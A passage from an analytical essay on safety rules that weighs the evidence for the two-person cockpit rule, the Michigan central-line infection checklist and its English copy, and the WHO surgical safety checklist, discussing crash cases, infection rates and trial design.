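| LAM 470, 2013 | 33 | Established | Locked out |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | 150 | Established | Locked out |

In five of the six cases, the pilot acted after being left alone. If one of the pilots is out of the cockpit for two minutes in every hour of flight, or a thirtieth of the time, and the pilots had acted at random moments, the expected number of such cases would be 0.2. Three of the five cases are only probable, but the pilot had been left alone in two of the three established cases. Kenedi and colleagues conclude that these pilots waited for their colleague to leave. Three of the five crashes happened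 before 2001, so the reinforced door can't have made them possible, although it later made it harder for the other pilot to get back in.

The pattern shows that these pilots preferred to be alone, but it doesn't show that a flight attendant would have stopped them. On the Japan Air Lines flight, the first officer and the flight engineer had to wrestle the controls from the captain and regained only partial control. The aircraft came down in Tokyo Bay, though 147 people survived. Kenedi and colleagues doubt that a single attendant could overpower a determined pilot. Attendants also have less medical and psychological screening than pilots, and the rule lets them into a cockpit that in some aircraft has an axe within reach.

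A second person in the cockpit may matter more as a deterrent than for their physical strength. A pilot who would act only when alone may never act if the airline ensures that someone else is always there. Kenedi and colleagues cite a study of private flying in which the odds that a crash was a suicide were about 35 per cent lower with a second person on board. But private pilots choose whether to take a passenger, and those planning suicide may choose to fly alone. This would produce the same figure even if passengers never deterred anyone.

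LAM Mozambique Airlines already had a two-person policy when the captain of flight 470 crashed an Embraer 190 in Namibia on 29 November 2013. Three flight attendants and an engineer were on board, so someone was available to sit in. *Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash* (Moores, 2016) reports that investigators heard no conversation on the recording after the first officer went to the lavatory, which suggests that nobody had taken his place. The captain set the target altitude to 592 feet, about 3,000 feet below ground level, and the aircraft descended on autopilot. The first officer could be heard on the recording banging on the door. The investigators praised the airline's safety procedures as well above the international minimum, but cited the apparent breach of the two-person rule as a contributing factor. They called on Mozambique's aviation authority to ensure that airlines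 followed the rule.

China Eastern flight 5735, by contrast, may have crashed with more than one person in the cockpit. The Boeing 737 plunged from 29,000 feet in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. In early May 2026, the American accident investigators, who had helped recover the data, released their analysis in response to a freedom-of-information request. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash and showed that the engines' fuel switches had moved to "off" during the cruise.

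The control wheels then moved back and forth during the dive. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, the former accident investigator Jeff Guzzetti interprets this as a fight over the controls and the dive as deliberate. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agrees that the commands came from the cockpit but says the evidence of a struggle is inconclusive. The flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, and the Americans did not release the voice recording.

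These are the views of outside experts, not official findings. China is responsible for the investigation and has released very little from it. If the experts are right, the crash shows that a second person, possibly even a second pilot, can be present from the start and still fail to save the aircraft. Turning off both engines takes only a moment, and the aircraft may already be in a dive by the time anyone reacts.

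### How much the rule could prevent

The benefit formula starts with how often the failure happens, and an estimate exists for seizures like the one on the Lufthansa flight.

The Spanish investigators take this estimate from a 2019 study that EASA commissioned on age limits for pilots. It assumes that each pilot has a 0.05 per cent chance of a seizure per year, or five seizures a year among 10,000 pilots. A pilot who flies 500 hours a year spends roughly a twentieth of the year in the air, so a twentieth of the seizures, or 0.25 a year, should happen in flight. The investigators describe this figure in their main text as the number of seizures per year, but the calculation in their annex shows that it covers only those in flight.

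The 10,000 pilots together fly 5 million hours a year, so there is one in-flight seizure for every 20 million pilot hours. Each flight has two pilots, so the rate is one for every 10 million flight hours. An American study of airline pilots in the 1990s found a similar rate, with six neurological cases among 39 incapacitations. Its published rate implies about 87 million flight hours, or one neurological case for every 14 million.

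If one of the two pilots is out of the cockpit for two minutes in every flight hour, as assumed above, each pilot is alone for one minute per hour. Two minutes per hour is equivalent to one eight-minute break every four hours, and the Lufthansa captain was away for eight minutes before he first tried the door. On this assumption, one in-flight seizure in 60 would happen to a pilot who is alone. Among 10,000 pilots, that would happen about once in 240 years.

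If the average flight lasts two hours and has two pilots, the 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025 amount to about 155 million pilot hours. With that many hours each year, pilots would have almost eight seizures in flight annually, and about once every eight years a pilot would have one while alone in the cockpit.

Most of these would end like the Lufthansa flight, with the autopilot still on. If one in ten would cause a crash, an attendant could prevent eight in ten of those crashes, and crews followed the rule nine times in ten, the rule would prevent about one crash per century worldwide. Nobody has measured any of these three rates.

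Pilots also lose consciousness for reasons other than seizures. In a British study of the 1990s, 20 incapacitations were complete, and four of these had a neurological cause. If seizures therefore account for a fifth of complete incapacitations, and the other assumptions hold for the rest, the benefit is five times as large as for seizures alone, or about one crash prevented every 20 years.

The frequency of deliberate crashes is somewhat better known, but the share the rule could stop is unknown. Kenedi and colleagues' table has five cases of a pilot acting alone in 34 years, or about one every seven years. If the rule stopped or deterred half of these pilots, and crews complied nine times out of ten, it would prevent one crash in about 15 years. If it stopped only one in ten, it would prevent one in about 75 years. The benefit against malice could therefore be larger or smaller than the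 benefit against incapacitation, depending on the share of these pilots the rule would stop.

The same is true of the harm. One crash every 20 years is about one in 800 million flights at the current level of traffic. To be worthwhile against incapacitation alone, the rule would have to cause fewer crashes than that, whether through a distracted pilot, an accidental touch of a switch or an intruder at the open door. By the rule of three, being reasonably sure that it does would take about 2.5 billion flights without such a crash, which is more than 60 years of world traffic. Regulators know of no incidents, which is reassuring about common problems but can't show whether these crashes are rare enough.

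### Why accidents do not provide an effect size

Crashes by pilots alone in the cockpit are too rare to measure the rule's effect by comparing crash rates at airlines with and without it. At the rate in Kenedi and colleagues' table, there would be only about 15 in a century.

The researcher would also not know how many flights to put in each group. The Spanish investigators report that EASA did not know how many airlines required two people in the cockpit. Airlines have adopted the rule, dropped it and in some cases may now be adopting it again. An airline with the rule may not follow it on every flight, and no published figures show how often crews comply.

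Whether the rule seems to work depends on how we classify the crashes of LAM 470, Germanwings 9525 and China Eastern 5735. LAM had the rule and Germanwings did not. EASA lists China among the countries where the rule is mandatory. If it already applied there in 2022, when China Eastern 5735 crashed, two of the three crashes happened under the rule, which makes it look useless. If we instead count who was in the cockpit, a pilot was alone in two of the three, LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525, which makes the rule look promising.

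The rule's successes are also hard to see. If an attendant's presence discourages a pilot from acting maliciously, there is no incident to report. If an attendant sees a pilot collapse and opens the door, there would be a record, so incident reports could provide better evidence on incapacitation than on malice. The reports would have to state who was in the cockpit, how long it took to notice the problem and how long the other pilot took to return. But the European incident database often omits even the medical cause, which was missing from 164 of 257 cases in the 2019 study on age limits.

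### A second occupant is not a second pilot

There is much stronger evidence that two pilots are safer than one when a pilot becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), an EU-funded study of single-pilot operations for EASA, cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand commercial flights had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely each time.

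This comparison probably overstates the benefit of a second pilot. When a lone pilot falls ill but recovers in time to land, the case may never appear in an accident database, whereas a second pilot is likely to report it. The charter aircraft were presumably also smaller and less automated. Still, 51 safe landings out of 51 is hard to explain without the second pilot.

A flight attendant provides only part of this protection. That part would have been enough in the Lufthansa case, because the attendant could have called back a healthy captain who was a few steps away. But the attendant could not have replaced either pilot, so if the captain had also been ill, nobody could have landed the aircraft.

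A second pilot can also spot subtle incapacitation, such as when a colleague misses a call or responds oddly to a checklist, whereas EASA's training for attendants covers only obvious incapacitation. In a survey for the same research project, with about 4,000 usable answers, crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include plain tiredness, but it is thousands of times the rate of complete incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues also describe cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions, as a cornerstone of flying with two pilots, and an attendant can't do it.

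Aircraft manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. Under one proposal, described in the final report of an EASA research project, one pilot would fly for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. A more radical version would have only one pilot on board. *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) quotes the project's 2025 conclusion that, with today's cockpits, an equivalent level of safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, quotes a similar conclusion about one pilot in the cruise. These conclusions do not prove that such flights would be more dangerous, but regulators put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had originally planned to decide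 by 2027.

Rutten and colleagues considered using a flight attendant as the back-up pilot. Every flight would need an attendant who was trained enough to help land the aircraft and kept in practice, which would use up some of the savings from having only one pilot.

In late September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly older models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, alone (*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, 2026). The FAA had certified these models for two pilots but had granted exemptions since 1984. When it granted the first one, it argued that no data showed that flying similar Citations with one pilot was less safe than flying these models with two.

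The main reason was that training providers were not following the conditions. Of 14 providers in one category, 13 had lost their exemption or failed to get it extended, because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the FAA's questions. The FAA found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device and improper checks of pilots, some with falsified records. It also had no good way to supervise the pilots, since the exemptions belonged to training companies that had no part in the later flights.

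The FAA also cited 18 years of accident data, in which the older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other Cessna jets flown by one pilot. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison does not show what a second pilot would add. The gap could come from the age of the aircraft, their design, the poor training or the way their owners use them. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, so a group that flew twice as many hours would have twice the rate even if each hour were equally safe.

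In October, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, described the figure differently, saying that the accident record of the exempted flights was more than twice that of *two-pilot* operations (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026). If the FAA has such a comparison, it would be much more relevant than the one in the notice.

*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the association Citation Jet Pilots filed freedom-of-information requests for the data behind the FAA's decision to end the exemptions. The National Business Aviation Association objected that the FAA had not directly notified the operators. The industry groups say the decision punishes pilots who followed the conditions along with those who did not. They have proposed allowing single-pilot flights again with additional training and a separate certification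 of the modified aircraft, and Bedford has agreed to keep talking.

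## The central-line checklist in intensive care

Central lines are tubes through which many intensive care patients receive drugs and fluids. Infections from them are common enough for hospitals to track changes in their number, whereas plane crashes are too rare to show whether the two-person cockpit rule works. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cite an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, causing up to 28,000 deaths. After they reported a steep fall in infections in Michigan, hospitals around the world tried to copy the state's approach.

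### Five steps and what came with them

A central line, or central venous catheter, is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein until the tip lies close to the heart. It can cause bloodstream infections by letting bacteria and fungi past the skin. According to *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011), the biggest contributor to these infections is how staff insert and look after the line.

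Peter Pronovost, a critical-care physician at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues picked five steps from the guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They chose the ones with the greatest effect on infections and the fewest obstacles to adoption:

- Wash your hands.
- Use full barriers, such as a sterile gown, gloves, a mask and a large drape over the patient.
- Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
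- Avoid the femoral vein, in the groin, if possible.
- Remove lines that the patient no longer needs.

Removing the line differs from the other steps because staff have to decide each day whether the patient still needs it. A checklist used during insertion can't cover those later decisions, so the Michigan units discussed removal on their daily rounds.

The Michigan programme, the Keystone ICU project, began in October 2003. Johns Hopkins ran it with the state's hospital association, and the units that joined had 85 per cent of Michigan's intensive care beds. Each unit wrote its own checklist, which had to keep the main principles.

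Doctors could follow the checklist only if they had the supplies it called for. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The project leaders wrote to the hospitals' chief executives and asked them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 did. Each unit also put together a cart with everything needed to insert a line, so that nobody had to search for supplies or do without them.

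A nurse watched each insertion with the checklist in hand and, except in an emergency, stopped a doctor who skipped a step. This reversed the usual order of authority on the ward. Some doctors worried about looking stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses worried about how the doctors would react. The project leaders told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever called, but some said the threat of a call was enough to make a doctor stop.

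Infection-control staff counted the infections every month. Each unit learned its own count and could compare its rate with the anonymized rates of the other units. Many units posted their figures on the wall, and some displayed the number of weeks since the last infection.

To join, a hospital needed a letter of commitment from its chief executive, an executive on the project team and a team leader who could spend about a tenth of their time on the project. When a unit did not send its figures, the project leaders contacted its chief executive. If the figures still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, but no unit withdrew.

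### What happened to infections in Michigan

Pronovost and colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days. Each day a patient has a central line counts as one catheter-day, even if the patient has several lines. Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 supplied usable data, covering 375,757 catheter-days.

The rate ratios in the table compare each period with the baseline, after adjusting for the size of the hospital and whether it was a teaching hospital. A ratio of 0.34 means 66 per cent fewer infections for the same number of catheter-days.

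| Period | Units reporting | Median infections per 1,000 catheter-days | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| While introducing the measures | 96 | 1.6 | 0.76 (0.57 to 1.01) |
| 0 to 3 months after | 96 | 0 | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.81) |
| 4 to 6 months | 96 | 0 | 0.56 (0.38 to 0.84) |
| 7 to 9 months | 95 | 0 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.65) |
| 10 to 12 months | 90 | 0 | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.63) |
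| 13 to 15 months | 85 | 0 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.68) |
| 16 to 18 months | 70 | 0 | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.50) |

The median of zero is the best known of these results and the easiest to misread. AHRQ PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017), a US government summary of a later analysis, credits the project with the near elimination of these infections. But the mean was still 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days at the end of the study, down from 7.7. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days per quarter, so at that rate it would average 0.7 infections per quarter. It would have none in about half of all quarters, so the median can be zero while patients are still getting infected.

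The mean also has a weakness. At baseline it was almost three times the median, so a few units must have had very high rates. Some of those units were probably having a bad few months and would have improved anyway. The rate ratio is the best of the three measures, and it shows an improvement of 66 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the means.

The study had no comparison group. It did not randomise the units, because all of them wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. Forty units had no baseline because they started immediately, and another eight did not report one. When Pronovost and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 53 units that had continuous data from the baseline onwards, the fall was even larger, with a final ratio of 0.15. They could not afford observers for the insertions, so they did not know how often doctors followed the five steps. The units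 had also introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme to improve their safety culture and measures against pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

The baseline period was only three months, too short to show whether infections were already falling. The ratios do not settle this either, because infections fell by between 8 and 24 per cent from each period to the next, with no sudden drop. If the rate had been falling by 14 per cent a quarter without any effect from the programme, every ratio would have been within the confidence interval in the table. That would be a very steep trend, equivalent to a fall of 45 per cent a year. Pronovost and colleagues point out that there were no similarly large falls outside Michigan at the time, though they had no data from the Michigan units that did not take part.

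### Whether the gains lasted and saved lives

Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010), in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, followed the units for another 18 months, and the reductions held. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from enthusiasm for a new project. It does not rule out a long-term decline unrelated to the project, or a return to average rates after an unusually high period, since either would also leave rates low.

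*Reality Check for Checklists*, a University of Pennsylvania article by Nichols, cites an estimate that the project saved more than 1,500 lives in 18 months. Preventing central-line infections cannot have saved that many. Before the study, the units reported 695 infections a year, or about 1,040 in 18 months. Even if 35 per cent of those infections had been fatal, the rate implied by the highest national estimate, preventing all of them would have saved about 365 people. The figure of 1,500 may include lives saved by the project's other measures.

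Researchers later used insurance claims to compare deaths among patients aged 65 and over in 95 Michigan hospitals and 364 hospitals elsewhere in the Midwest. Between 13 and 22 months after the project was introduced, the odds of dying in hospital were 24 per cent lower than before in Michigan and 16 per cent lower in the other hospitals. The difference was statistically significant, but the other hospitals achieved most of the same improvement without the project. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) notes that deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more in the Keystone hospitals. This is a serious qualification because a hospital can reduce deaths on its own wards by discharging dying patients sooner.

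The gap also looks too large for central lines to explain. The Michigan hospitals in the comparison had about 45,000 of these admissions a year. If one patient in ten died in hospital before the project, the gap between 24 and 16 per cent is about 340 deaths a year. Preventing 66 per cent of the 695 infections would have saved at most about 160 people of all ages. Either the rest of the project also saved lives, or Michigan's hospitals were improving for some other reason. A later trial of checklists in Brazilian intensive care units found better care but no reduction in deaths.

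### The English copy

In April 2009, England's National Patient Safety Agency launched Matching Michigan, a programme to bring infections in English intensive care units down to Michigan's final mean of 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. Almost every unit took part, and 215 sent in data.

By the end of 2010, the mean rate in adult units had fallen from 3.7 to 1.48, a reduction of 60 per cent. The English units had joined in four groups, one after another, as in a stepped-wedge trial, but the order was not randomised. Had this been a simple before-and-after study, the reduction would have looked like a major success.

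Infections were also falling in the units that had not yet started. Each new group of adult units started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Rates fell no faster after the training than before it. The programme did not target bloodstream infections that patients had picked up before arriving in intensive care, but these fell in parallel with the infections it did target. Units that attended both training days sent in more complete data than the rest but did not have lower infection rates.

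England's Department of Health had promoted much the same steps for central lines since 2007, and the government had imposed targets and inspections on hospitals to reduce infections. Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, fell by half between 2008 and early 2011.

The programme may still have helped. Its materials were on a public website from the start, so the waiting units could copy them, and some may have tried harder because they knew their turn was coming. In either case, the programme would have contributed to the trend that made its effect hard to detect.

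The infection counts were rough. Evaluators checked 17 units and found that some took eight times as many blood samples per patient-day as others, and a unit that tests more often will find more infections. However, outside reviewers agreed with the units in 94 per cent of cases on whether a positive blood test meant a central-line infection.

England's result changes how we should read Michigan's, because it shows that infections can fall fast without any detectable contribution from the programme under study. Between the first and last quarters of the English data, the rate fell by about 15 per cent a quarter. A decline at almost exactly that pace would produce the Michigan figures even if the programme there had no effect. The comparison is loose, because the first English quarter came from only 15 adult units in one region.

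Michigan had more room to improve, since its mean infection rate at the start was twice England's and few of its hospitals had chlorhexidine in their kits. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a cluster randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the Keystone programme improved faster than the background trend. That trial is the best reason to think the programme itself prevents infections where they are still common. The 66 per cent fall in Michigan probably combines the programme's effect, the trend and a return to the average, and the data do not show how large each part was.

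### The list or the programme around it

The press credited Michigan's success to a simple checklist. Pronovost disagreed. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2009), which he co-wrote, describes Keystone as a complex effort to change culture and organisation. Nichols quotes the essay's view that a simple checklist can achieve, "on its own, not much". Bosk and colleagues also object to the comparison with pilots. They think airport baggage handling is closer to medicine, because the bags come in all shapes, change hands repeatedly and are often in poor condition. Luggage still goes missing even though baggage handlers use checklists.

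In Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, Pronovost says that checklists improve recall, prompt people to do every step and make the minimum expectations clear. The disagreement is about how much of the fall in infections these benefits can explain.

How a checklist can help depends on why doctors skip steps. If they forget, a reminder should help. But a junior doctor in England told Dixon-Woods and colleagues about inserting central lines with only gloves for protection, because the senior doctor on duty did it that way and allowed no other. This doctor had not forgotten the steps, so a checklist could help only if it gave someone the authority to object.

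*Explaining Michigan* makes the fullest case for the programme. Many people handle a central line, so when an infection develops, nobody can tell whose carelessness caused it. Each can also assume that being careful makes no difference if others are careless. A nurse who watches a doctor and signs the checklist makes that doctor's conduct visible. On this account, the list matters mainly because it shows the nurse what to look for and gives her strong evidence to cite when she objects.

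Dixon-Woods and colleagues give the infection figures a similar role. Many intensive care doctors regarded these infections as an unavoidable part of the job. That view became hard to maintain when they saw that other units had far fewer. The project leaders also told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Teams met every six months at workshops with up to 500 people and talked regularly by phone, so staff in a unit with a poor record risked losing the respect of people they knew.

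This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Two of its five authors had led the programme. The other three relied on the original plan, the published reports and interviews with the leaders, because nobody had studied the wards while the project was running. They also examined only a successful programme, so the workshops and phone calls might have looked just as important even if chlorhexidine alone had reduced the infections. They call their conclusions hypotheses.

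Dixon-Woods and colleagues could observe the English programme more closely, spending about 910 hours in 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five others it had boosted efforts already under way, and in the remaining 11 it had changed little.

Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should go through the checklist while inserting the line, and only two consistently did so. But the doctors generally washed their hands well and routinely used chlorhexidine, and the two units outside the programme also followed the recommended practices. These units had learned the five steps without relying on a bedside list.

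The units had not relied on the kind of social pressure used in Michigan either. Only three of the 17 displayed their infection rates, and only three handed out the survey meant to start a discussion about safety. The teams did not meet again after the training days, and so few people joined the conference calls that the organisers dropped them. Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that hospitals can achieve good practice in many ways.

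The transformed unit came closest to the Michigan story. Its first figures revealed a high infection rate that nobody had suspected. A determined senior doctor then asked experienced nurses to watch line insertions and interrupt if they saw a mistake, even when he or another senior doctor was inserting the line. Infections fell to zero, but the unit adopted the checklist, the observer and the measurement together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Elsewhere, staff dismissed high infection rates as bad data and changed nothing, which suggests that measurement is not enough unless someone the staff respect acts on the results.

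A later Keystone project raises further doubt about how much the network itself achieved. Hospitals in the project were supposed to follow a set of treatment steps for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Overall, they improved no more than other hospitals did at the time. Deaths fell more at those that followed the steps closely than at hospitals outside the project, but not at those that followed them loosely. Belonging to the network did not guarantee that staff would follow the steps. Hospitals that followed them closely may also have been better run in other ways, which could explain part of the fall in deaths.

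### An experiment that would separate them

*Explaining Michigan* proposes studying whether measuring infections and reporting the figures to staff can reduce infections without the rest of the programme. There is already weak evidence that it can. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* cites two studies in which infections fell in units that belonged to a surveillance network, where hospitals count infections by the same definitions and compare results. Neither study was randomised, and the guideline classes its advice on this point as expert opinion.

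A cluster randomised trial could test the checklist and monthly feedback by assigning intensive care units to receive one, the other, both or neither. Every unit would have chlorhexidine and a stocked cart, so that supplies could not explain a difference in infections. Independent staff would count infections in every unit, but only the units assigned to feedback would see their results.

If the list works mainly as a reminder, infections should fall in units that have it, with or without feedback. If infections fall mainly because of measurement and social pressure, feedback should reduce them even in units without the list. Observers would need to record which steps doctors skipped and whether they forgot them or decided against them. To test the effect of the nurse's authority, half of the checklist units could also let nurses stop a doctor, while the other half used the list only as a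 reminder.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the infection rate without either measure is 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days and feedback reduces it to 1.0. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 80,000 catheter-days with feedback and as many without. A typical Michigan unit had 150 catheter-days a month, so the trial would need almost 90 such units for a year, and more if it were a cluster trial. Finding out whether the checklist and feedback reinforce each other would take several times as many. The trial also has to be larger when infection rates are lower, so the question was easiest to answer before hospitals had made most of their progress.

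Researchers now have better records. England had no national count of these infections before Matching Michigan. In 2011, a group of professional and public bodies began building a permanent one, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* covers its first six years of results, from April 2017 to March 2023. A new study could compare each unit with several years of its own history, instead of the three months available in Michigan.

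## The WHO surgical safety checklist

The Michigan units wrote their checklists for one short procedure. In June 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a single checklist for almost every kind of operation, in rich and poor countries. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who had written about the pilots' checklist in *The New Yorker*, helped create the WHO list. The first study found about half as many deaths after hospitals adopted it. Five years later, a far larger study in the Canadian province of Ontario found no clear benefit, and surgeons still disagree about why.

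### Nineteen items at three pauses

The surgical team stops three times: before the anaesthetic ("sign in"), before the first cut ("time out") and before the patient leaves the operating room ("sign out"). The sign in needs only the nurse and the anaesthetist, but everyone in the room takes part in the time out.

| Pause | What the team confirms aloud | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Patient's identity, operation, site and consent | Wrong patient or wrong operation |
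| | Mark on the site | Wrong side of the body |
| | Check of anaesthetic equipment and drugs | Faulty machine or missing drug |
| | Pulse oximeter attached and working | Unnoticed fall in blood oxygen |
| | Known allergies | Allergic reaction |
| | Difficult airway or risk of inhaling stomach contents | No way to get air into the lungs |
| | Risk of heavy bleeding | No lines or fluids ready |
| Time out | Everyone's name and role | Staff too shy to speak up |
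| | Identity, operation and site again | Wrong patient, operation or site |
| | Surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss | Team unprepared for a difficult step |
| | Anaesthetist's concerns | Unvoiced concern |
| | Nurses' concerns about sterility and equipment | Unvoiced concern |
| | Antibiotic within the past 60 minutes | Missed or late antibiotic |
| | Scans on display | Missing scan, or another patient's |
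| Sign out | Name of the operation performed | Wrong record |
| | Count of swabs, needles and instruments | Object left inside the patient |
| | Label on any specimen | Lost or mixed-up specimen |
| | Problems with equipment | Same fault in the next operation |
| | Concerns about recovery | Ward staff unaware of a known risk |

Most of the items check work that staff should already have done, much like a pilot's do-verify list. But six of them, including the introductions and the questions about concerns, have no correct answer and give people a chance to say something they might otherwise keep to themselves. A nurse who doubts that the instruments are sterile may not dare to interrupt a senior surgeon, but can more easily mention it when her turn comes. These items are also the easiest to rush through, because people can quickly say "no concerns" without having thought about it.

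### Eight hospitals, then the world

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. It followed 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after, until discharge or for 30 days. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. That is about one fewer death per 140 operations and one fewer patient with a major complication per 25.

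Gawande called the results "startling" in Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). By then the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had set up nationwide programmes for the checklist, although no one had tested it against a comparison group.

As in Michigan, the hospitals had help beyond the checklist itself. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader where the hospital had been falling short, supplied a training video and visited in person. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

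Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. The share given timely antibiotics rose from 56 to 83 per cent, and the share whose identity and surgical site were confirmed aloud rose from 54 to 92 per cent.

Not every hospital's results fit the idea that these six steps caused the improvement. One hospital in a rich country carried out all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. This was the only statistically significant fall among the four hospitals in rich countries. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams did them. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

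One of the poorer hospitals fits the idea much better. Timely use of antibiotics there rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Excluding this hospital, complications overall fell from about 10.0 to 7.1 per cent.

Haynes and colleagues cite research in which well-timed antibiotics reduced wound infections by 33 to 88 per cent. On those figures, the better timing across all eight hospitals would have cut infections by roughly 11 to 46 per cent. Infections actually fell by 45 per cent, from 6.2 to 3.4 per cent of patients. Antibiotics could therefore explain the whole fall, but only if they work as well as in the most favourable study. The halving of deaths is harder to attribute to any step on the checklist.

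In 2010, a Dutch study tested a much longer set of checklists called SURPASS (Surgical Patient Safety System). Its 11 lists contain nearly 100 items and follow the patient from before the operation until discharge. According to a summary by the law firm Patrick Malone & Associates, the share of patients with complications fell from 15.4 to 10.6 per cent in the six hospitals that used SURPASS, and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Five comparison hospitals did not improve, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation, although the hospitals were not assigned at random.

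SURPASS and the WHO list differ so much that the Dutch result is weak evidence about the WHO list alone. A later Norwegian study added the SURPASS lists for the periods before and after surgery to the WHO list. According to HCPLive's *Surgical Checklists Improve Patient Outcomes* (2020), complications, repeat operations and readmissions all fell. This study was not randomised either, but it suggests that a list used only in the operating room may miss preventable errors elsewhere.

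### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this policy as a natural experiment. It compared operations at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced the checklist and the other beginning three months after. The periods contained 109,341 and 106,370 operations, together 28 times as many as in the first study.

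The risk of death in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Unplanned returns to the operating room became slightly less common, but blood clots in the deep veins and the use of ventilators became more common.

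Urbach and colleagues point out that their study would have detected effects as large as the earlier ones, but it was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. They would have needed almost 300,000 operations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent.

O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, expected fewer complications among children after the same policy. They compared about 14,400 operations before the checklist with a similar number after it. The complication rate went from 4.08 to 4.12 per cent. The study is not a wholly independent test, because it examined the same policy in the same province, and anything that went wrong with the policy would have affected both studies.

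### A randomised trial and two large programmes

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial whose clusters were five surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications, including minor ones, fell from 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 12.4 per cent of 3,083 with it. When teams completed all three parts of the checklist, the figure was 11.5 per cent.

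The death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this could easily have been chance. Nearly all of the fall occurred at the smaller hospital, where the rate dropped from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, while at the larger one it dropped from 1.4 to 1.3.

The trial's result on complications has two weaknesses. The trial had only five clusters, and the researchers did not calculate how much patients in the same department resembled one another, so the uncertainty is probably larger than published. The main adjusted analysis also left out the 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist.

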